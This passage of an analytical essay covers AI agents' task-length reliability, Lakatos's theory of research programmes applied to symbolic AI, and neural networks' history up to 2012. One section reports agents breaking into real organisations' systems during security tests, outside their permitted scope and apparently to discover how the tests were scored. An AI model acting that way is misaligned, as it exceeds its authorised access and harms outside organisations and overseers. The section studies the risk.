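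*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, they would be about three times shorter. The constant-risk assumption fits people less well. They succeeded at about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half and more than 20% of those lasting 12 hours, but a constant risk would give a 12-hour success rate of 0.4%. (Ord's paper gives 6.25%, an arithmetic error.) Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, or that the human curve mixes people of different ability.

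### The gap for Claude Opus 4.5

Claude Opus 4.5 seemed not to fit the constant-risk model at all. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR originally estimated its 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes), the longest METR had published. Constant risk would then predict an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but the published figure was 27 minutes, about the same as for older models.

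It is tempting to read this as two measurements that show a brilliant but unreliable agent. But METR reads both values off the same fitted curve, so the steepness of the curve fixes the ratio between them. METR (2026) gives the relation:

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/steepness)

The two published values correspond to a steepness of about 0.58, whereas the ratio that constant risk predicts would give about 1.22. The mismatch therefore shows that the fitted curve was much flatter than Ord's model allows, but it doesn't establish that the agent was observed to fail a fifth of its 27-minute tasks.

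A few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve. METR tested this on the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. METR also found in early 2026 that a mistake in its method had made all the curves slightly too flat, and the original figures for Opus 4.5 predate the correction. Errors in the estimated human times probably also lower the 80% horizon.

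A flat curve can also come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on half of the tasks and 20 hours on the other half, with constant risk within each task. Its average success rate is 80% on tasks of about 21 minutes and 50% on tasks of about two hours, so the ratio of the two lengths is 0.18 instead of 0.32. METR found that real tasks differ in this way for GPT-5.

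Ord gave up the constant-risk hypothesis in early 2026. Hamilton (2026) had fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the risk change as a task goes on, and found that the risk fell for every model and fell faster for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord found this convincing, though he was puzzled that Opus 4.5 had much the same pattern of falling risk as other models, despite its unusual gap. He also pointed out that Hamilton's curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does, although both fit the data about equally well. Nobody therefore knows how long a task these agents can handle with 99% reliability.

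Ord may have conceded too soon, because Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like these can't show whether risk falls during a task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same shape. Repeated runs provide more information. If risk is constant, two attempts at a one-hour task carry as much total risk as one attempt at a two-hour task, so the chance that both short attempts succeed should equal the chance that the long one does. If risk falls as a task goes on, the long attempt should have the better chance.

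In METR's data, Zhao found no clear sign of falling risk for any model. Risk seemed to rise for the five strongest models in the older data, but this rise vanished in the newer data when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. Zhao adds that tasks may get harder for an agent faster than they get longer for a person. Only experiments that vary the length of the same task can separate this effect from a real rise in risk. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) comes closer to such an experiment. It found that a steady proportional decline in success, which is what constant risk gives, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, models stayed nearly perfect up to a certain length and then dropped sharply.

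### Failures that require ability

So far a failure has meant not finishing the task, which is tolerable for much software work. If a program doesn't run, someone can throw it away and let the agent try again, whereas a car crash can't be undone. An agent that succeeds half the time can therefore be useful, but only if its failed attempts do no harm.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests, well outside the tests' intended scope. METR investigated the OpenAI case and concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored. In September, the press reported that OpenAI had shelved a planned model because it did not reliably stay within its permitted scope in internal tests.

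A weaker model with the same tendencies from training could not have failed in this way, because it would have got stuck long before reaching anyone else's system. METR noted in its original study that newer models adapted much better when something went wrong, while older ones often repeated the same mistake. This ability helps an agent finish long tasks, and presumably also helps it get past a barrier that was put there deliberately. The Cruise accident was similar on a small scale, since a simpler car that could only stop would not have dragged anyone.

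The UK's AI Security Institute made one direct comparison, in simulation and with some of OpenAI's safeguards switched off. GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute counted completed attacks, so Astra may have tried more often, succeeded more often when it tried, or both. The difference matters for a forecast because, if only the success rate per attempt rose, training that reduces attempts could still lower the number of completed attacks.

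This is a problem for the error-kind test. If a system is too weak to make a certain kind of error, its record looks as if developers had already fixed that error. A benchmark that records only whether the agent reached the required result might even count a run with such an error as a success. Researchers would have to record what agents do on the way to an answer, and keep counting these errors as the agents get stronger.

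## Lakatos's test and the history of symbolic AI

Lakatos's test uses records of how researchers changed their ideas when something failed, while the smooth-returns and error-kind tests use records of what systems did. Symbolic AI suits Lakatos's test because its supporters revised it many times over four decades, and its best-known critic called it a failure using Lakatos's term "degenerating".

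### How a programme defends itself

Imre Lakatos (1922–1974) was a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics who tried to improve on the work of his colleague Karl Popper. Popper held that a scientific theory must risk refutation by observation, and that scientists should drop it once it is refuted. Lakatos thought that good scientists often kept a theory despite contrary observations and were right to. For example, if the earth circles the sun, as Copernicus claimed, near stars should shift slightly against distant ones over the year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) notes that astronomers had accepted Copernicus's theory long before anyone detected this shift in 1838, nearly three centuries after he published.

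Every test of a theory relies on other theories, such as those about how a telescope works. A clash with observation shows that something in the combination is wrong, but not which part. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) concluded that refutation alone is not enough reason to give up a theory. Mercury's orbit contradicted Newton's theory of gravitation, but scientists rejected that theory only when they had Einstein's.

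Lakatos therefore assessed whole research programmes. A programme's hard core is the set of claims that its supporters won't give up. For Newton's followers these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. The core predicts nothing by itself. To work out where Mars will be tonight, a Newtonian also needs assumptions about the positions, masses and speeds of the sun and planets. Such assumptions form the protective belt. A failed prediction shows only that something in the core or the belt is wrong. The negative heuristic is the rule that researchers should leave the core alone and change the belt. The positive heuristic is a set of hints about what to change. For example, if a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian looks for an unseen body pulling on it.

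These two rules could protect any theory forever, so Lakatos needed a way to tell good repairs from bad ones. *Intellectual inflation* (Anta, 2025) reproduces his 1970 definitions. A programme makes theoretical progress if each new version predicts an unexpected fact, and empirical progress if observations confirm some of those predictions. It is progressive if it makes both kinds of progress and degenerating otherwise.

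The same repair can count for or against a programme. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers calculated where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 they found Neptune close to that place. When Mercury strayed, they looked for another planet but never found one. Newton's programme was still progressive overall, because Lakatos required only some of the new predictions to succeed. His example of degeneration was Marxism, whose followers had predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrialised society. When it happened in Russia, they explained why afterwards, but the explanation led to no successful new prediction.

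Mercury's orbit also led Lakatos to change what he counted as new. Einstein's theory explained the orbit, but astronomers had known about the problem for decades, so the explanation did not count as new under the original definition. Elie Zahar, who worked with Lakatos, proposed that a known fact should count if no rival programme predicts it and nobody designed the hard core to explain it. Einstein had designed his theory to solve other problems, and Mercury's orbit followed from its equations.

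### Feyerabend's objection

Lakatos denied that anyone can give a final verdict on a programme while it is still running, because a degenerating programme may recover. Branahl (2024), in *Stagnant Lakatosian Research Programmes*, explains that Lakatos wanted every revision to add new predictions but required only occasional confirmations. Lakatos never said how long researchers could go without a confirmation.

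An early verdict can turn out badly, as it did for Lakatos's own student Peter Urbach. In 1974, with Lakatos's active help, Urbach examined two programmes that tried to explain why groups differ in their average scores on intelligence tests. He judged the environmental programme to be degenerating compared with the hereditarian one. Thirteen years later James Flynn published evidence that scores had risen greatly from one generation to the next. Heredity couldn't explain this, since the high scorers were the children and grandchildren of the low scorers, and the environmental programme moved ahead.

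The philosopher Paul Feyerabend thought the lack of a time limit was fatal to Lakatos's test. If a degenerating programme has gone without success for twenty years, its supporters can always ask, "why not wait a bit longer?" He argued that if calling a programme degenerating means that scientists should leave and funders should stop paying, the verdict will end some programmes that would have recovered, and if it doesn't mean that, it forbids nothing. Lakatos replied that he was appraising programmes, not giving advice, and that supporters of a degenerating programme may carry on provided they admit how badly it is doing. Feyerabend compared this to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos left no developed answer, and the problem is still open.

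Part of the dilemma disappears if a verdict is only evidence about the odds of success. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a fail lowers a programme's chance of success from 20% to 8%. A funder who values success at ten times the cost of the remaining work should pay at 20% and stop at 8%, while one who values it at twenty times the cost should pay at either. The verdict is useful to both funders, even though they make different choices after a fail. But someone still has to choose when to assess the record, and Lakatos's definitions don't help with that.

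Branahl proposes a third verdict, "stagnant", for research programmes that can't be tested because of obstacles outside their supporters' control. His examples come from fundamental physics, where the necessary experiments may not be feasible. This verdict would keep some promising work from being judged a failure too early, but it hardly fits symbolic AI, whose researchers could run their programs and see them fail.

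### From theories to working systems

Lakatos wrote about theories, but AI researchers mostly build systems, and a program that plays checkers is neither true nor false. Anta contrasts scientific research, which seeks knowledge, with engineering research, which aims directly at technical progress. He also thinks a test based only on new predictions is too narrow even for science, because it does not count better models and explanations as progress.

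In *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, Dotan and Milli (2020) nevertheless find much of Lakatos's pattern in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data. Researchers commit to a model type, such as neural networks or decision trees, usually because of a striking success, which they take as a sign that the type will do well on many other problems with more work. When it does badly, they adjust its settings, such as the number of layers in a network, or blame a shortage of data or computing power. They look for the solution within the model type, much as Newton's followers looked for one within the laws of motion.

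However, a model type does not consist of hypotheses, so Dotan and Milli don't consider it a research programme in the full sense. They also point out that researchers' commitment to a model type affects how they measure success. Neural networks usually need a lot of data and compute, and other types can outperform them when these are limited. After a neural network's success in an image-recognition contest in 2012, researchers increasingly compared methods under conditions that suited neural networks. Supporters of different types may therefore disagree about which results count as progress, and so about whether a programme is progressive.

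Anyone who spends years on a method is betting that systems built with it will be able to do certain things. That bet can serve as the missing hypothesis, because it can turn out to be false. Deciding what should count as a new fact is harder. One workable answer, which follows Zahar's amendment, is an ability to do a task that the method's builders did not design it for. Someone should have predicted the ability from the method's central idea, and rival methods should not already have it. The builders also should not have added rules or training made for that task. Otherwise they could produce new facts whenever they wanted, which is Chollet's objection to benchmark scores.

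Lakatos once judged a research programme that made no predictions about the world, and his reasoning also applies to engineering. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had set out to show how far observations can support a scientific theory. Each attempt raised smaller problems, and solving some of these raised smaller ones still. By the end he was writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. The work looked busy and successful, but it was moving away from its goal. Lakatos accepted a change of problem if the new one was at least as interesting as the old. He called the change degenerating if the new problems were less interesting. In extreme cases, researchers were solving only problems they had created themselves.

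### From block worlds to children's stories

Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, called symbolic AI a "paradigm case" of a degenerating research programme. Dreyfus and Dreyfus, in *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, repeated the verdict about five years later. In their account, the programme began well in the 1950s, when Allen Newell and Herbert Simon showed that computers could do more than arithmetic. The symbols in a computer could stand for things in the world, and a program could supply rules for relating them. Newell and Simon went on to claim that intelligence itself, in people as well as machines, is the handling of symbols in this way. Dreyfus and Dreyfus describe this as an empirical claim on which the two men based a research programme, so it can serve as the hard core:

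| Lakatos's term | Newton's programme | Symbolic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hard core | Laws of motion and gravitation | Intelligence is the handling of symbols by rules |
| Protective belt | Positions, masses and speeds of the planets | Particular facts and rules, and ways of storing them |
| Positive heuristic | Look for an unseen body | Find the missing knowledge and add it |

The programme's best-known successes came in microworlds, simplified settings that leave out nearly everything in the real world. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU moved simulated blocks in response to commands in something like English. It seemed that researchers only had to combine such microworlds and make them more realistic. In 1967 Marvin Minsky predicted that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation".

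Symbolic AI ran into trouble around 1970, when researchers tried to write programs to understand children's stories. Stories leave out what every child knows, and the programs lacked the common sense of a four-year-old. Minsky had hoped cataloguing some ten million facts would be enough, but nobody knew how to organise so much knowledge, or how a program could find the few facts relevant to a particular sentence. In 1982 Minsky told a reporter that the AI problem was one of the hardest scientists had ever taken on.

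Newell and Simon replied to their critics that nobody had proposed another specific way intelligence could work, and they described this as the principal evidence for their hypothesis. The lack of an alternative was a reason to keep working on symbols, but it was not a confirmed prediction, and it lost its force when neural networks returned in the 1980s. Dreyfus thought their return completed the degeneration of symbolic AI.

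### Cyc

Douglas Lenat agreed with Dreyfus that the field had stalled, but he thought this was because his predecessors had not tried hard enough. In his view, they had chosen concepts that suited one narrow task, which brought quick results but left them stuck when they tried to extend the program. In 1984 he began Cyc, a ten-year project to write down the common knowledge that encyclopedias leave out, such as the fact that when George Bush is in Washington, his left foot is in Washington too. Lenat expected to need 10,000 to 100,000 times as much knowledge as a typical expert system contained. In a television series in the early 1990s, he said the project was going well and gave it a 60% chance of success.

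Dreyfus saw that his verdict depended on Cyc. If Lenat succeeded, the decline of symbolic AI would have been a passing change of fashion among researchers. He therefore tried to show that Cyc was bound to fail. His best argument was that the more a program knows, the longer it takes to find what is relevant, whereas people who know more about a situation usually find the relevant facts more easily. Lenat admitted that search would slow down. He planned to wait until Cyc could find useful analogies slowly, then investigate what extra knowledge people use to find them quickly, and add that knowledge too. Dreyfus objected that Cyc would have to search through the added knowledge as well, which might make the problem worse.

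Lenat's plan follows the positive heuristic exactly. The danger of this heuristic is that if the remedy for every failure is more knowledge, no failure can count against the idea that knowledge is all a program needs. But Lenat did make a risky prediction about Cyc as a whole. He expected that once people had entered enough knowledge by hand, Cyc would be able to add to it by reading books and articles, which no earlier program could do. Cyc was therefore a theoretically progressive step by Lakatos's definition, though the prediction had yet to be tested.

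Cyc never reached the point of educating itself from ordinary text. Lenat's team became a company, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s, and Cyc found paying customers. Lenat worked on it until he died in 2023. One failure is weak evidence against a forecast of 60%, which should be wrong four times in ten. It is stronger evidence against the symbolic AI programme, because Cyc was the programme's most serious attempt at the problem that had stopped it.

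Dreyfus was right about the outcome, but one of his reasons now looks doubtful. Lenat liked the example "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Dreyfus thought that understanding such sentences draws on our ability to imagine Mary's feelings and on our experience of moving around in the world. He suggested that a body might be necessary for common sense, even for someone who learned it from books. Language models have no bodies, but they now get most pronouns of this kind right. His other main claim, that common sense is largely a skill rather than a collection of facts and rules, has held up better.

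### The verdict under Lakatos's definition

Dreyfus defines a degenerating programme differently from Lakatos. In his version, an approach succeeds in a limited area and attracts followers, then runs into important phenomena that it repeatedly fails to handle. The programme stagnates, and researchers leave when a better approach appears. Dreyfus and Dreyfus shorten this to early success, unexpected problems and abandonment.

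Lakatos thought that every programme has stubborn problems at every stage, so having them doesn't make a programme degenerate in his sense. Neither does being abandoned, which is a choice researchers make. Under Dreyfus's definition, the neural networks of the 1960s were also degenerating, because they had early successes and hard problems, and most researchers left them for symbolic AI. Yet Dreyfus was delighted by their revival. He may therefore have judged symbolic AI correctly, but for the wrong reason.

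To check, one can list what each stage of the programme led its supporters to expect:

| Stage | Expectation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First problem-solving programs | Computers can solve problems by handling symbols | Confirmed |
| Microworlds | The same methods will extend to realistic settings | Not confirmed |
| Story understanding | Enough facts and rules will give a child's common sense | Not confirmed |
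| Expert systems | Specialist rules are enough in areas that need little common sense | Confirmed, but short of the best experts |
| Cyc | Enough everyday knowledge will let a program learn by reading | Not confirmed |

Dreyfus's verdict still holds for the goal that Minsky and Lenat set. From about 1970, the programme's predictions about common sense repeatedly failed, and its supporters responded mainly by adding knowledge. They also worked on problems that the programme itself had created, which is what Lakatos disliked in Carnap's work. Dreyfus points out that the problem of putting everyday knowledge into formal rules arises only if one assumes that common sense comes from a vast store of facts. Much of the effort on Cyc went into deciding how to represent and index such facts.

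Expert systems are the main difficulty for the verdict. DENDRAL worked out a molecule's structure from mass spectrograph readings, and MYCIN diagnosed blood diseases from test results. Dreyfus and Dreyfus present such programs as a return to isolated domains after the defeat over common sense, though work on DENDRAL had begun in 1965. They accept that the programs worked in the real world. Edward Feigenbaum, who developed DENDRAL, believed that specialists follow rules they are no longer aware of, so he expected a program with the same rules to match them. The programs generally did better than beginners but worse than the specialists who had supplied the rules.

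Someone who applied Lakatos's original test in the early 1980s would have seen a revised programme with new predictions, several of them confirmed, and would probably have called it progressive. If the goal was general intelligence, that verdict was wrong. The adapted test does better, because expert systems showed no ability on tasks their builders hadn't designed them for. Every new field needed new rules from new specialists, and MYCIN's knowledge of blood was no help in chemistry.

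But the adapted test would have given the wrong answer for chess. Deep Blue could only play chess, and it reached its goal in 1997, five years after Dreyfus published his verdict. Looking for abilities on unplanned tasks therefore makes sense only when the goal is general. A supporter of symbolic AI could also claim Deep Blue as a late confirmation, since Simon had predicted a computer champion and the program handled symbols by rules that people had written. But Deep Blue won by fast search rather than the human-like reasoning that Newell and Simon had hoped for. Whether its victory belongs to their programme depends on how one words the hard core, and Lakatos's definitions don't settle that.

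Dreyfus also went further than Lakatos would have when he wrote that there was no reason to think symbolic AI could ever succeed. Lakatos held that a degenerating programme could always recover, and Dreyfus himself admitted that nobody had proved symbolic AI impossible.

### Is AI itself a programme?

*Is Artificial Intelligence a Degenerating Program?* (Strom and Darden 1996) reviews Dreyfus's book at length in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, and its title extends his charge against symbolic AI to the whole field, though as a question. Kevin Korb, a computer scientist at Monash University, made the charge a statement in the subtitle of a November 2012 lecture, "AI as a degenerating scientific research program". The announcement, reproduced in IEET's *A History of AI* (2013), quotes him as saying that AI had achieved a great many things, "but where is the AI?" He listed three common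 answers: Dreyfus's view that traditional AI can't simulate human intelligence, the view that success was a decade or two away, and the view that it would take many scientists many generations.

Korb asks how far AI is from its goal, which Lakatos's test doesn't measure. A programme that will take many generations can be progressive throughout, if it keeps making new predictions and some of them succeed. It is also doubtful whether AI as a whole can be progressive or degenerating. The theories in a programme share a hard core, but symbolic AI and neural networks rest on opposite ideas about whether people should write a machine's knowledge or the machine should learn it. They share a goal, but a verdict on the whole field can miss the decline of one and the rise of the other. Korb spoke in the same year as the image-recognition contest that started the rise of deep neural networks.

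## Neural networks from 1986 to 2012

Neural networks are the hardest case for the three tests, because most researchers gave up on them twice and they succeeded anyway. Interest collapsed around 1970, revived in 1986, faded again in the late 1990s and returned for good after 2012. Anyone who judged the approach during either lull would have had reasonable grounds to conclude, wrongly, that it would fail.

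The first lull followed a 1969 book in which Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits on what a perceptron with a single layer of adjustable weights can do. For example, it can't tell whether the number of lit points in an image is odd or even unless it has an impractically large number of parts. The proofs did not apply to networks with more layers. Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgment" that extending perceptrons to more layers was sterile, but most AI researchers treated the question as settled.

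Nobody had yet shown convincingly how to train the extra layers. When a hidden layer lies between input and output, each weight affects the output along several paths, which makes it hard to tell which weights caused a mistake. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams publicised a solution called back-propagation, as Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* recounts. The program works backwards through the layers from the error at the output, calculating how a small change in each weight would change the error, and so which way to adjust that weight. A two-volume book on the new networks sold 6,000 copies on the day it came out.

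### A deserved chance to fail

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus welcomed the revival. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), they wrote that researchers had given up on neural networks too early, but that the approach "may simply be getting a deserved chance to fail", as symbolic AI had. By 1992, in a part of Hubert's book that the brothers wrote together, they thought that failure "looks likely". The field was still booming, so they based this judgment on what they argued networks lacked, not on a slowdown.

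Examples alone never settle how a pattern should continue. Someone who sees 2, 4, 8 may expect 16, because each number doubles, or 14, because the steps grow by two. People mostly agree on which continuation is natural, but a network doesn't share that sense. It should treat new cases of the same type in the same way, but what counts as the same type depends on who is judging. If the network gives an unexpected answer, one can say either that it failed to generalise or that it was following a different rule all along.

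Designers can reduce the ambiguity by building a network that can learn only certain kinds of rule. Dreyfus and his brother accepted that this works for small problems with an agreed answer. But they said that in ordinary life the right generalisation depends on the situation, and a restricted network would have only the intelligence its designer had built in for one situation. They also objected that people who label all the examples are supplying the intelligence themselves, and have to notice when the world has changed. After the oil crisis of 1973, even an expert might not have known which answers to teach. They suspected that a network would need something like a human brain, body and emotions to generalise as people do.

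Dreyfus illustrated the point with a story in which the army trained a network to pick out photographs of a forest with tanks half hidden behind the trees. The network did well on photographs from the original set that it hadn't seen before, but failed on a new set. Someone then noticed that the original photographs with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

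There is no good evidence that this happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many versions of the story, which disagree about the weather, the film and whose tanks they were, and finds no primary source. It traces the story to a speculative question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s. *Detecting Tanks* quotes another paper from 1992 that tells the story in nearly the same words as Dreyfus but calls it a "legend". The problem described in the story is real, however. In 2016 researchers deliberately trained a program to tell wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, to see whether people would notice. At least one writer has since described that result as an accident.

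The Dreyfus brothers were right that examples alone don't determine a rule, but more varied examples rule out more of the wrong rules. If the army had photographed tanks in all weather, shadows would not have separated the photos with tanks from those without. Only experiments could show how far more varied examples would help, and in 1992 nobody had the means to run them. The brothers called substantial progress highly unlikely in the foreseeable future partly because of "practical limitations on computer memory size", so their case was partly a forecast about hardware.

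### Signs of a stall

Researchers hoped that in a network with many hidden layers, called a deep network, the early layers would learn simple features such as edges and the later ones would combine these into whole objects. Back-propagation worked badly on such networks. It corrects a weight in an early layer according to how strongly that weight affects the output, and this effect has to pass through every later layer. Each layer multiplies it by some factor, typically less than one. If the factor is r and there are n later layers, the correction is proportional to r^n. If r is 1/4, about a thousandth of the correction is left after five layers and a millionth after ten. The early layers then barely change, so the later ones receive nearly random features. This is called the vanishing gradient problem, because the full set of corrections is called the gradient.

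A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Finding that boundary is a mathematical problem with a single best solution, whereas the outcome of training a neural network depends on its random starting weights and on many settings, which researchers then chose largely by experience. In 2003 Simard, Steinkraus and Platt wrote in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* that neural network research had slowed because people thought the training required "arcane black magic".

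In 2000 the organisers of NIPS, a leading conference on neural networks and other learning methods, reportedly pointed out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, while those with "support vector machines" were more likely to be. The correlation shows how unfashionable neural networks had become, but not whether reviewers disliked the topic or stronger researchers had moved to other ones. Either way, it doesn't measure what the networks could do.

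### Signs of progress

During the same years, neural networks read a growing share of America's cheques. NCR built Bell Laboratories' digit recogniser into its commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996. *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks* (Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio, 1997) gave the volume as millions of cheques a month. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) gave it as several million a day. These figures show that banks found the system accurate enough to pay for, but not that it was improving, since volume also grows as a company sells more machines.

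The accuracy figures come from MNIST, a benchmark of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing. The best neural networks of the mid-1990s got 0.7% of the test digits wrong. A support vector machine later reached 0.6%, and in 2003 Simard and colleagues set a new record of 0.4% with a convolutional neural network. This kind of network looks for the same small patterns at every position in the image, so it needs far fewer separate weights.

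They also gave their networks more to learn from by distorting the training images. Simple distortions shifted, rotated or stretched a digit. Elastic ones bent it irregularly, in imitation of an unsteady hand. The table shows the share of test digits each network got wrong:

| Network | Original images | Simple distortions | Elastic distortions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with one hidden layer | 1.6% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
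| Convolutional | not reported | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The plain network's errors fell by more than half with no change to its design, and it matched the best specialised network of the mid-1990s. Simard and colleagues suggest that faster machines also helped. Their hardware was about 30 times as fast as in similar experiments eight years earlier, so they could make hundreds of passes through the data.

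The backgammon program TD-Gammon was a different kind of advance, because it learned without expert principles or examples labelled with the correct moves. It played hundreds of thousands of games against itself and used the results to learn to estimate how good each position was. Dreyfus reported in 1992 that it played like a good human tournament player and matched the best programs built by other methods. He considered it a small step in the right direction, since people also learn most skills by trial and error. But he saw no way for such a program to handle situations unlike any it had met, or to work out which features of a situation mattered.

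All these successes were in narrow domains. A digit belongs to one of ten classes and sits alone in the middle of a small image, and backgammon has fixed rules and a clear winner. These successes did not show whether networks could recognise objects in ordinary photographs.

### What changed after 2005

In 2006 researchers found a way around the vanishing gradient. They trained the first layer to capture regularities in unlabelled images, then the second layer on the output of the first, and so on. They then trained the whole network on labelled examples. This layer-by-layer pre-training gave the early layers useful starting weights, so the tiny corrections they received later mattered less.

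On MNIST, though, the new technique lowered the record error rate only from 0.40% to 0.39%, a difference of one digit in the test set. It mattered at that point because it made deep networks trainable, especially when labelled examples were scarce.

The other change was in hardware. Graphics processors, designed for video games, do many simple calculations at once, which is what a neural network requires. Researchers had run networks on them by 2005 with modest gains, but had to write the calculations as drawing operations. In 2007 the manufacturer NVIDIA released a general programming language for its chips, and by 2009 one group had convolutional networks running about a hundred times as fast as on an ordinary processor.

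Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, then asked whether deep networks really failed under plain back-propagation or just needed more training. They used no pre-training and no convolution. A graphics card sped up the main calculations 40 times, and the program distorted the training images afresh on every pass, so the network hardly ever saw the same image twice. They trained five networks:

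| Hidden layers | Weights | Test errors | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 million | 0.49% | 23 hours |
| 3 | 3.3 million | 0.46% | 44 hours |
| 4 | 6.7 million | 0.41% | 67 hours |
| 5 | 12.1 million | 0.35% | 115 hours |
| 9 (narrower) | 8.9 million | 0.44% | 108 hours |

Without the graphics card, training the best of these networks would have taken about six months. Cireşan and colleagues say that processors were at least 20 times slower when researchers first tried such networks on MNIST, more than a decade earlier. The same training would have taken about ten years on one of those processors, so nobody in the 1990s could have discovered that it worked.

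The result matters mainly because a simple, supposedly unworkable method had caught up with the complicated ones. The record itself is less impressive. Cireşan and colleagues call their 0.35% error rate significantly better than the earlier 0.39%, but the difference is 4 digits in 10,000, which chance could easily produce. There was also little left to gain on this benchmark, since many of the 35 digits the network missed are ambiguous and its second choice was right for 30 of them. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) then combined several such networks and outperformed every published method.

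Researchers soon applied neural networks to harder tasks. In 2009 Hinton started a summer project on speech at Microsoft, and within months he and two students had matched a system the company had worked on for more than ten years. The large drop in telephone speech errors came in 2011. In 2012 Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever entered AlexNet, a deep convolutional network running on graphics processors, in the annual ImageNet contest for recognising objects in photographs. According to Communications of the ACM, AlexNet greatly outperformed all its competitors, including programs with specialised algorithms that researchers had refined for years.

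### Old ideas with more data and compute

Back-propagation, convolutional networks and distorted training images were all in use before 2000, and results on the MNIST digits suggest how much they could gain from more resources. In 1998 a plain network with hidden layers of 1,000 and 150 units got 2.45% of the test digits wrong, even with distorted images in its training set. The smallest network in the table above, with layers of 1,000 and 500 units, got 0.49% wrong, a fifth as many errors. It was the same sort of network with more weights, a greater variety of distortions and far more training.

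Some ideas were new. One was pre-training, although it proved unnecessary on MNIST once there were enough distorted images to train on. Another was ReLU, a rule for turning a unit's total input into its output. ReLU outputs zero for a negative total and leaves a positive one unchanged. Older rules flattened out for large inputs, which shrank the corrections passing back through the unit, whereas active ReLU units pass corrections back at full strength. Dotan and Milli note that many people consider the change to ReLU essential to the revival.

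Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", which is a reasonable reading of their experiment. The conclusion is less certain for photographs, because AlexNet combined several new techniques with faster hardware and a database that holds over 14 million images by Dotan and Milli's count. The contest result can't show how much each contributed. Still, the main obstacle in 2005 was at least partly a lack of scale, which experiments at the time couldn't distinguish from a flaw in the method.

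### The tests in 1995, 2000 and 2005

To apply the three tests, we need a goal that someone could have named at the time. A fair one is a method that learns to recognise speech and everyday photographs about as well as people do. Neural networks have since come close to it or reached it on the benchmarks described earlier. Using only evidence from before each date, the results look like this:

| Test | 1995 | 2000 | 2005 |
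|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth returns to more data | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Smooth returns to more layers | Too little evidence | Unclear | Fail |
| Error kind, on digits | Too little evidence | Pass | Pass |
| Error kind, on speech and photographs | Too little evidence | Too little evidence | Too little evidence |
| Lakatos's test | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Data is marked as passing because of the 1993 learning curves for digit recognition and the later gains from training on distorted images. The evidence for adding layers was mixed. In 1998, networks with two hidden layers did better than those with one, but by 2005 researchers who had tried more layers had found little or no benefit in plain networks, and the vanishing gradient was a convincing explanation.

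On digits, the remaining errors looked like those that training was already removing. A leading network misread 82 digits in 1998. Some were ambiguous, and others were clear but in a handwriting style that was rare in the training set. More examples could fix the second kind of error. But errors on isolated digits were weak evidence of what a network would get wrong in a photograph of a street. The Dreyfus brothers had named a likely category of error, mistakes about what counts as similar, but they had no figures to show whether such mistakes were becoming less common.

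By 1995 networks had shown several unplanned abilities, which count as new facts under Lakatos's test. NETtalk, trained by back-propagation, had learned to read English text aloud intelligibly, and the same basic method had worked for digits and backgammon. Over the next ten years networks mostly improved at tasks they could already do, and support vector machines read digits about as well. The programme's boldest prediction, that deeper networks would learn much more, had no clear confirmation. A strict judge would have failed the programme in both 2000 and 2005, though a lenient one might have counted commercial cheque reading as a confirmation.

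The smooth-returns test therefore gave a false fail if the observer asked about layers in 2005, and so did Lakatos's test in 2000 and 2005. In both cases the observer would have treated an experiment that nobody could yet run as one that had failed. The philosopher of physics Branahl's third verdict, "stagnant", fits neural networks in those years much better than it fits symbolic AI, because computers were too slow to test the central prediction.

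An observer who looked only at whether a method improved with more data would have avoided the mistake, but an investor could not have used this test to choose between neural networks and support vector machines, because both would have passed it in 2005. Support vector machines' error rate fell from 1.4% to 0.6% when researchers also trained them on distorted images. Neural networks overtook them on speech and photographs within a few years.

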